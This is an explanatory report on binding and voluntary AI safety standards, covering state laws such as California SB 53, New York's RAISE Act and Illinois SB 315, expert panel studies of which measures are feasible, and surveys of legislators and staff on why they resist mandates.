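# Binding and voluntary AI safety standards: what legislatures will pass and why they resist mandates

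## What binding and voluntary AI safety standards are

An AI safety standard is a rule or agreed practice for keeping an AI system from doing serious harm. The debate over these standards mostly concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, and the few companies that train the most capable ones. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A standard might call for them to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, protect the model's weights (the trained numbers a thief would need to copy it), report accidents to a government office, or hold a model back until a safeguard works.

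A binding standard, or mandate, is one that a law sets or adopts and backs with a penalty or an order for those who fall short. A company can adopt a voluntary standard, and later drop it, without breaking any law. Lawyers draw roughly the same line between hard law and soft law. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual trade-off: soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, but courts won't enforce it, while hard law carries penalties but can be out of date before a legislative committee approves it.

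Much of the legislative fighting is over laws that fall between binding and voluntary standards, either by holding a company to rules it wrote itself or by letting it use a voluntary document as a defence in court. Safety standards are also a small part of AI lawmaking. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decision-making software, and almost 150 became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The few laws on frontier models address catastrophic risk, which they typically define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

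### The steps from company policy to licence

Private company policies are the least binding standards. Microsoft, for example, wrote its own Responsible AI Principles and decides whether its products meet them. If they don't, the worst consequence is bad publicity. Frontier developers generally have a more specific policy called a safety framework, which describes in writing the severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

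Some voluntary standards are public pledges. Sixteen AI companies agreed to one, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined afterwards. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI instruments by the Washington think tank CSIS, the wording is light, probably because the companies helped negotiate it in the weeks before the summit. No government office checks whether the signatories comply, but outside groups publish grades, and a company that breaks its commitments gets a poor grade.

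A standard written by a government agency can still be voluntary. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It describes a process for organisations to assign responsibility for AI risks and to identify, measure and deal with them. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers similar ground, and a company can pay an outside certifier to confirm that it conforms. Neither document specifies how safe a model has to be, so a law that made them compulsory still wouldn't set a level of safety. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before release.

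Governments can go a little further and reward a company for following a voluntary standard, usually with protection in court. Texas has done so since January 2026, with NIST guidance as the standard. If a case reaches court, a judge checks whether the company followed the guidance, and a company that didn't loses only that defence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, offered a much larger reward as introduced in February. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would escape liability for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also comply by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements.

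The mildest kind of binding standard is the transparency mandate, a law that requires developers to publish or report what they do but doesn't set how safe a model must be. The leading example, California's SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks. The state enforces it with civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

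Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the framework it wrote for itself, and whether that framework covers the topics the act requires. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

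Under a performance standard, the legislature or a regulator, rather than the company, sets the level of safety a model must reach. The developer chooses how to reach it, and a regulator or court decides whether the model meets the standard and can penalise the developer if it doesn't. New York came close to adopting such a standard. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required developers to implement safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul objected on signing that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 answered that objection by aligning the act with California's law.

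The strictest standard is licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A public body sets the conditions and decides whether to grant the licence, and releasing without one is itself an offence. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Some officials in the Trump administration spoke of an "FDA for AI" in 2026, referring to the agency that approves drugs before sale, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the June order expressly rules this out. Illinois forbids large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is a register rather than a licence. The closest recent American example of a power to block models came from export control law. CSIS records that on June 12, 2026, the federal government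 issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

Binding standards differ in who decides the central question of how much risk is too much. California and Illinois let each company decide and then hold it to its written answer, which it may change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under a performance standard or a licence, someone other than the company would decide, but no US state has either in force for frontier models.

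### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A legislature that wants a technical rule but would rather not write it can refer to a document written by someone else. The effect of that reference depends on the verb in the statute.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act turned NIST's voluntary guidance into an obligation, at least on paper. The act dealt with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending, and it required companies that used high-risk systems to implement a risk management programme. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, the programme had to align with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or a recognised equivalent. Companies that followed one of these also gained a defence against the state attorney general. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a NIST-style programme as a way to demonstrate "reasonable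 care", the act's general duty.

The Colorado AI Act was repealed on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had complained about the act's complexity when he signed it, companies objected, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. The replacement relies on notices to consumers, explanations of adverse decisions and a right to human review. It removes the duty of care, the risk management programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

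Texas uses the same NIST material as part of a legal defence. Its statute, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), forbids a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it couldn't. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review process while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Fryc describes this as a defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework, but the company must also have found the violation itself. A company that finds it through adversarial testing or a user's complaint gets the same protection without following any framework, so the statute's incentive to adopt NIST's guidance looks fairly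 weak.

The Texas text refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so when NIST revises its guidance, the content of the legal defence changes without a vote by the Texas legislature.

Other state laws use weaker language. California requires large developers to describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, so a company can report that it does very little. New York's provision is similar. Montana requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management framework that considers outside standards. Among bills pending in early 2026, one in Washington state would presume that a company following NIST or ISO 42001 had met the law, and one in New York would let the attorney general choose which standards counted alongside NIST's.

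In California and Illinois, a developer can also choose to make a federal standard binding on itself under state law. State officials may designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of the state requirements. Once it does, failing to meet the federal document violates California law, even if the document was originally only guidance, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In Illinois, a federal regime qualifies only if it includes independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

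A legislature can also turn an industry practice into law without citing any document. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Legislators made the frameworks compulsory because some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act puts four broadly worded duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice details how to meet them.

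Voluntary standards can matter in court even where no statute mentions them. Negligence cases turn on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and judges often admit industry standards as evidence of what that requires. Fryc argues that courts already use frameworks like NIST's this way for AI, and that the frameworks are therefore becoming de facto requirements. That seems premature, because the decisions cited for the general principle involve a school district and a cruise line, and the ones on punitive damages involve makers of cars and tyres. Extending those decisions to AI developers is reasonable, but it is still a prediction. Following a standard also doesn't always protect a defendant. In one of the cited cases, a manufacturer had followed industry standards while resisting safer designs for economic reasons, and its compliance did not prevent punitive damages.

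Governments can also use purchasing and budgets to press organisations to follow a voluntary standard. NIST published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. According to Liu, federal auditors reorganised their annual reviews around it in 2016, and a 2017 executive order and budget memo gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors followed, and Ohio, Utah and other states later gave companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programmes matched the framework or a similar standard. The framework remains voluntary for private infrastructure companies in general. The White House could press agencies without a new law because it controlled their money, but it had no such control over the wider economy. The Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code, needed a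 statute to bind private companies, but no one in Congress sponsored one.

### Feasible, effective and desirable

Arguments about AI policy often confuse whether a measure can pass with whether it is any good. Political feasibility is the chance that a legislature enacts a measure and that it then stays in force. Effectiveness is whether the measure would reduce the harm it targets. Technical feasibility is whether anyone knows how to do what it requires. Desirability is whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which depends partly on a person's values.

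The technical feasibility of mandatory third-party audits is uncertain. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 because, according to the California State Assembly, the AI auditing industry was still nascent. Illinois chose 2028, which will work only if enough competent auditors exist by then. An audit on the Illinois pattern should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it would do much less about a framework that was too weak to begin with.

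People who agree on all of that can still disagree about whether audits are desirable. When European negotiators argued over outside evaluations in the code of practice, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act. CSIS found that outside checks appeared in both the California and the New York bills but were removed amid industry opposition. Illinois enacted them in July 2026. Someone could consistently hold that audits are worth having, that the auditors aren't ready, and that a mandate has the votes to pass in Illinois but not in California.

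Researchers pair feasibility with different criteria when they survey experts on AI safety measures. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were, and summarised the answers by calling some measures more "promising" than others. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on effectiveness and feasibility instead. The same measure could therefore do well in one study and badly in the other, even if the experts' views stayed the same.

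People tend to forget that a politically feasible law must stay in force as well as pass. Colorado's act was no longer in force two years after it passed. State laws also face preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, so Congress can override a measure even if the state legislature keeps it.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | What it does | Status |
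|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Transparency mandate | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas | Business and Commerce Code, chapter 552 | Bans listed abuses; defence cites NIST | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Transparency mandate | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Transparency mandate; audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US federal government | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary pre-release access | Signed June 2026; no binding statute |
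| European Union | AI Act | Binding duties; voluntary code for the detail | In force |

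## What expert panels judge feasible

Several groups of researchers have asked experts which AI safety measures are worth having and which are feasible. A common method is the Delphi study, in which participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again in one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and the later rounds let people drop opinions based on a misunderstanding.

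The study that deals most directly with binding and voluntary standards comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Romanosky and colleagues ran it online in January and February 2025 with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds, the experts judged how well 11 categories of legal and policy measure might reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control.

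### Why RAND's panel favoured voluntary measures

The experts considered most of the 11 categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. The three least promising were mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits, and government-imposed restrictions on actors.

A ThinkTankWeekly summary of Romanosky and colleagues gives average effectiveness scores of 3.3 for measures aimed at AI developers, 3.0 for those aimed at users without bad intentions and 2.3 for those aimed at malicious users, presumably on a five-point scale. That order makes sense because developers can be located and have assets and reputations to protect, while someone planning an attack is already prepared to break the law.

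RAND says the panel had 24 experts, while ThinkTankWeekly says 16. Delphi panels usually lose people between rounds, so 16 may be the number who finished. The two accounts also differ on desirability. ThinkTankWeekly says the experts found nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only their feasibility. RAND says desirability was uncertain for most categories, and its own account is safer to rely on. The study therefore doesn't show that the experts wanted mandates but thought them infeasible.

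An advantage of the two favourites is that neither needs an act of Congress. A company can start its own bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Developers and researchers can agree on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer first and publishes after there has been time for a fix. The study also recommends legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who test a model in good faith. These depend more on government than the other two, because a developer can promise not to sue a researcher but can't prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

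Mandates face more obstacles because a legislature has to pass the law, an agency has to find people to enforce it, and someone has to work out how to tell whether a model complies. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the experts saw both political and practical obstacles, so their feasibility ratings are hard to interpret. One expert might have rated mandatory audits lower because Congress would never vote for them, and another because there weren't enough qualified auditors in early 2025. A shortage of auditors is a much more temporary problem, since an auditing industry can grow in a few years, especially if a law creates demand.

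An expert could favour a voluntary standard and still hope for a mandate later. The ThinkTankWeekly summary describes voluntary standards as scaffolding for later requirements. That hope is realistic, given that California's SB 53 turned a practice the major developers had already adopted into a legal requirement.

In a second RAND report, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) go further in looking for ways around the legislature. They start from the premise that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They drew on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a scenario. They suggest, among other things, that large purchasers, investors and insurers make safety practices a condition of doing business. These practices would remain voluntary in law, but a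 developer that couldn't get insurance without them might feel it had little choice.

By the end of the RAND study, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. This shift would be evidence about politics only if they were reacting to the news. They may have been, since Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety the same day. The Delphi method could also have caused the shift, because each round shows participants other people's objections, and it is easier to think of a reason a law will fail than a way it will pass. And if eight of the 24 experts did drop out, the average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, as long as the optimists were more likely to leave.

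### What European experts wanted and what they expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a European study, separated what experts hoped for from what they expected more clearly. It surveyed 29 experts in two rounds between April and June 2024, as the EU was completing its AI Act. It used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus. In the first round, the experts rated eight statements about the future on two five-point scales, one for probability and one for desirability.

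Two of the statements described things the experts didn't want, such as regulation driving companies out of Europe. The average ratings for the other six were as follows.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 | 1.47 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies for AI | 4.14 | 2.82 | 1.32 |
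| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's success in AI | 3.95 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | 0.68 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models | 3.33 | 2.68 | 0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 | 0.60 |

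All six statements scored higher on desirability than on probability. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap" and stress that the most desirable policies were among the least feasible. The scores show a gap, but they are weaker evidence that desirable policies tend to be improbable. Severe restrictions on large models, for example, were both the least probable and the least desirable of the six outcomes. The two widest gaps are for global governance and citizen participation, neither of which has much bearing on whether a legislature can pass a safety standard.

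The statement about severe restrictions on large models is the closest to a strict binding standard. Of the experts, 48% thought such restrictions desirable or very desirable, 29% were neutral and 24% thought them undesirable. On probability, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose "neutral". Overall, the experts mildly doubted that governments would impose such restrictions, but did not rule it out.

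The experts were much firmer about voluntary measures. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One wrote that "competition and market dynamics make self-regulation wholly unsuitable". Ojanen and colleagues add that the panel thought softer, voluntary measures were more probable given political realities. The experts may well have believed this, but none of the eight statements they rated for probability was about a voluntary measure, so the claim must rest on their written comments.

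The panel also rated measures to help EU regulation cope with new technology. Sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities scored highest, at 4.44 out of 5. Developing standards with industry scored 3.56, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision before full compliance, scored 3.39. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on continued political commitment than on clever drafting. They describe the European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify its digital laws, including the AI Act, as a test of that commitment.

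### How the panels can all be right

RAND's panel put mandatory audits near the bottom of its list in early 2025, but a December 2024 survey of 76 specialists put third-party audits near the top of 27 measures for reducing the risks of general-purpose AI. Depending on the kind of risk, 62% to 87% of the specialists agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be.

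The two results are compatible because the 76 specialists didn't have to consider whether a legislature would require audits. Voluntary audits would count equally. RAND's experts were judging a legal mandate in the United States, which legislators would have to write and pass.

Europe's experts were answering yet another question, because the EU had already decided to regulate. When they rejected self-regulation, they were saying how an existing law should develop. They also had different dangers in mind. RAND had asked specifically about catastrophes, while the European experts were asked to pick the most prominent risks to democratic societies. Of these experts, 55% chose the concentration of power in AI companies and only 23% chose the safety and security of advanced systems.

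A larger and more recent panel helps explain why experts so often want rules that they don't expect to get. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from around the world in three rounds in late 2025. Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote the RAND study, is also one of the many co-authors of this one. The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks they assessed each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far higher bar than the one in US state laws. Even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the experts still put five of the risks above 10%.

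These experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies, including governments and regulators. Responsibility covered whether an actor can address a risk, whether it ought to, and whether it contributes to the harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on the same study, defines the second of these as how far the actor "should proactively lead or initiate efforts" against the risk. An expert could therefore give a government a high score for responsibility while expecting it to do nothing.

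Competition between developers, and between countries, was one of the two risks with the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Peter Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, argues in an MIT Sloan article that this competition gives labs and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety, so that "laws, treaties, and other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary". This is a good argument for binding rules, because a company that restrains itself voluntarily may lose business to one that doesn't. But legislators can apply the same reasoning to countries and conclude that a strict law would give a rival the lead. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that talk of an AI race has this effect in Europe, making the more desirable policies look like ways to lose. If so, the gap between what experts want and what they expect is partly due to this rivalry, as well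 as to ordinary pessimism about politics.

| Panel | When | What the experts judged | Result most relevant to mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 76 specialists | Published December 2024 | Effectiveness and technical feasibility of 27 measures | Third-party audits near the top |
| Ojanen and colleagues, 29 European experts | April to June 2024 | Probability and desirability of policy outcomes; agreement with EU options | 80% against continued reliance on self-regulation |
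| Romanosky and colleagues, 24 US experts | January to February 2025 | Desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of US measure | Mandatory standards and audits among the least promising |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 international experts | Late 2025 | Severity of 24 risks and responsibility for them | Developers and governance bodies most responsible |

### How much weight the panels can bear

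The two panels that asked about political prospects were very small. If 16 people rate something on a five-point scale, one person switching from the top score to the bottom moves the average by 0.25. ThinkTankWeekly reports a difference of only 0.3 between measures aimed at developers and measures aimed at well-meaning users, so a couple of people could account for it. The lower score for measures aimed at malicious users is harder to attribute to so few people.

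The European averages have a similar problem. With about 22 people and the spread of answers that Ojanen and colleagues report, each average has a standard error (how much it would vary from one sample to another) of roughly 0.2. The gaps between desirability and probability for global governance and citizen panels are much too large to be noise, but I am less sure about the gaps of around 0.6. Desirability and probability also aren't really measured in the same unit.

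A panel's results may depend more on who takes part than on how many do. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, and 29 (14%) answered at least one round. Only three came from industry, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the panel more confident in formal regulation. A panel with more company lawyers would probably have viewed self-regulation more favourably. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this, since a panel of 272 can lean the same way as a panel of 29. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise expert beliefs and aren't calibrated forecasts.

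Technical expertise also helps little in predicting what a legislature will pass. Someone who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities can help judge whether an audit would catch them, but a committee vote in Springfield depends on party leaders, lobbyists, the governor's plans and what else is on the calendar. RAND's participants included policy experts, who should be better at predicting votes, but even they were asked about politics in general rather than a particular bill in a particular state.

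The RAND panel's judgments are also too old to describe the politics of 2026. The panel met four months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill, when no state had yet passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It also met before the AI security incidents of 2026. RAND published the results on March 25, 2026, more than a year after the last round, and by then California and New York had both enacted frontier AI laws.

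### RAND's forecasts against the record

The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. It has adopted none so far, but that period runs until at least 2030, and the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections could change the odds.

Romanosky and colleagues expected that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary action instead, and this has held up well. State lawmakers introduced nearly twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Most of those bills were unrelated to catastrophes, so the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are better evidence. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) still saw a political opening for the states in November 2026, unless Congress acts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that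 how California carries out SB 53 matters for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Voluntary measures have also advanced. By October 2026, the White House and some of the leading AI companies had released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That objection is about whether the pact will work, so it doesn't count against a forecast that such pacts would be feasible.

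The panel's ranking of particular measures looks worse. Illinois enacted mandatory audits in July 2026, less than four months after RAND published a study that ranked them among the least promising options. That ranking reflected doubts about desirability as well as feasibility, so it was not simply a prediction that no state would pass an audit law. The Illinois requirement is also fairly mild, because the audit mainly checks a company against a framework it wrote. Still, a legislator who used the ranking to judge what could pass would have given up on audits too early.

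Restrictions on actors also ranked low, but the June 2026 export control directive on two Anthropic models looks a lot like one. The directive needed no new statute, which suggests that gridlock in Congress is a poor predictor of how the executive branch will use its existing powers.

The experts' doubts about mandatory safety standards still look justified. Before its law took effect, New York dropped the requirement to guard against unreasonable risk. Colorado repealed its duty of care, and no state has a performance standard in force for frontier models.

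The panel seems to have underrated the range of options between a voluntary standard and a strict mandate. Disclosure was one of the two subjects it favoured most, and it expected incentives to bring it about, but California and Illinois required developers to report serious incidents. Connecticut tried another mixed approach in the spring of 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state created a pilot programme under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. A company certified by one of them has an advantage in court, but not complete protection from liability. AI Frontiers criticises such schemes because developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which rewards lenient ones, and it proposes mandatory insurance instead. Illinois developers will also hire their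 own auditors. Letting developers choose who checks them may have made these laws easier to pass, but it could also make the checks less effective.

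## What legislators, their staff and voters say

A few researchers have surveyed officeholders and their staff directly, rather than relying on experts to guess how legislators will react to a safety mandate. Most respondents wanted government to regulate AI in some way. Fewer of the surveys asked whether the rules should be binding, and the parties differ more on that question.

### How many officials favour regulation

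The largest of these surveys covers local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the questionnaire, and another 504 did a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

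Across 2022 and 2023, 64% of the officials agreed with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government" and 16% disagreed. Agreement rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

These officials don't vote on state or federal laws, and their answers are more than three years old. The statement is also so broad that people who want chatbots labeled and people who want them licensed could both agree with it. On a narrower item, 72% said that regulation to make deployed AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" would benefit the country, but they may have had very different regulations in mind.

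For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They received 129 responses, about 2%, and none came from California or Texas. Of those who answered, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, but only 45% would support a law "requiring companies to perform risk assessments for certain AI products".

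The same survey asked what form regulation should take. Among Democrats, 67% preferred "hard" governance (formal government regulation) and 33% preferred "soft" governance (less formal oversight). Among Republicans, 38% chose hard governance, 53% soft governance and 8% self-regulation by industry. Republicans were overrepresented in the sample. Weighting the answers by each party's share of seats suggests that about half of state legislators preferred formal regulation, well short of the 65% who wanted to start regulating now. The estimate of half could easily be wrong by ten points or more, because the survey had so few responses and probably overrepresented legislators already interested in AI.

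Congressional aides write much of the text that members of Congress vote on. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% of aides favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. Another 37% wanted only federal regulation, 3% only state regulation and 3% regulation by executive order. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* publicised the result on February 3, 2026, while the White House was pressing for preemption.

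HillFaith gives no sample size, and few people would reject a combination described as reasonable. The aides were also choosing who should write the rules, so the result is evidence of their views on preemption but not much evidence of how strict they want the rules to be.

Another Capitol Pulse survey, reported in HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, asked aides whether government or private industry should regulate AI. Among Democratic aides, 96% chose government, as did 77% of Republican aides. The headline figure of 86% is the average of the two parties' figures. It can't be the share of all aides, because the article gives higher figures for both age groups, 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones.

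Staff can favour AI regulation without expecting it to pass. In a Punchbowl News survey on Capitol Hill, apparently from early 2024, only 13% of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, compared with 82% for the bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority.

### The reasons they give for holding back

The best evidence on why federal lawmakers hesitate comes from interviews. For *Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) held 23 interviews with 25 members of Congress and staff, and another 23 with 24 people in the AI industry. They chose people for their seniority and experience with AI and promised them anonymity. At the time, the 118th Congress was ending without having passed any of the 150 AI bills the researchers were tracking.

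Losing innovation was a prominent worry. Republicans were more sceptical of regulation, but people in both parties tended to describe innovation and safety as a trade-off. A career staff member said every policymaker's first objective should be for the United States to have the most advanced AI ecosystem.

Competition with China adds to this worry. One House staffer imagined looking back in three years and finding that China had overtaken the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar public statements. Republican senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats also talk about the race, but they more often argue that well-designed rules would help the United States lead it.

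Other interviewees thought the evidence of harm was too thin. One staffer said Congress is most comfortable reacting to a big problem, and Carvão and colleagues found that the lack of an immediate AI crisis made regulation seem less urgent. This reason has since weakened. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September 2026 lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals in response to cyber incidents.

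Some legislators also fear choosing the wrong rule for a technology that changes quickly. A House staffer said members were "almost afraid to try to push one solution" because any solution could have real consequences. Research funding and voluntary guidelines are safer choices because they don't force anyone to rebuild a product, and Congress can revise them later.

Lack of expertise is a more disputed explanation. Carvão and colleagues reject the common claim that nobody in Congress understands AI, pointing to briefings, task forces and the Congressional Research Service. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026) still describes a gap and recommends that Congress build independent expertise so that it relies less on industry briefings. Both could be right, because a staffer may understand how a model works and still have no independent way to check a company's claim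 that a testing rule is unworkable.

Carvão and colleagues describe themes without saying how many interviewees raised each one, so the interviews don't show which reason is most common. The surveys contain a few related figures.

| Reason for holding back | Closest count | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lost innovation | At most 27% thought AI's social and ethical risks would be easy enough to handle, given its benefits for innovation | 129 state legislators, 2021–22 |
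| Competition with China | None | |
| Too little evidence of harm | None | |
| Too little expertise | Just over half did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI | 1,028 local officials, 2022 and 2023 |
| Fear of freezing a fast-moving technology | At most 35% preferred waiting to regulating now | 129 state legislators, 2021–22 |

None of these figures quite measures why people oppose mandates. A town councillor who feels uninformed about AI, for example, may want the federal government to regulate it for that reason.

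Legislators' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Several congressional staff told Carvão and colleagues that large companies had outsized influence over AI policy, and a Senate adviser called industry's position "crucial, maybe the most important honestly". A senator might oppose a bill because a big employer does, but would be more likely to talk about innovation in public.

### How AI became a partisan issue

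State legislators agreed about AI surprisingly often before 2022. To find out when they stopped agreeing, Jacobson and colleagues studied the hearings and votes behind four AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They found four things that can divide legislators by party: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who testifies, and which existing policy field the bill falls into.

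How the problem was defined mattered most in Idaho. In 2019 a Republican representative proposed a bill on the software that courts use to help decide who should stay in jail before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to find. Supporters dropped the bias requirement and argued for transparency alone. The legislature, which had a large Republican majority, unanimously required public access to the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets.

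The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, helped draft the Idaho bill. Those companies stood to lose business if courts used software to release more defendants. Republicans can be receptive to regulation when an established industry wants it.

Illinois legislators disagreed over what kind of rule to impose. A 2019 law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of those employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Some Republicans voted against it as a burden on business, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

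Colorado's two laws show that Republicans don't always prefer the weaker rule. Under a 2021 bill, insurers would test their own pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations testified against it or sought major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill temporarily stopped police and schools from acquiring new facial recognition systems. It was a much more forceful measure, yet some Republicans voted for it. All six academics who gave evidence supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

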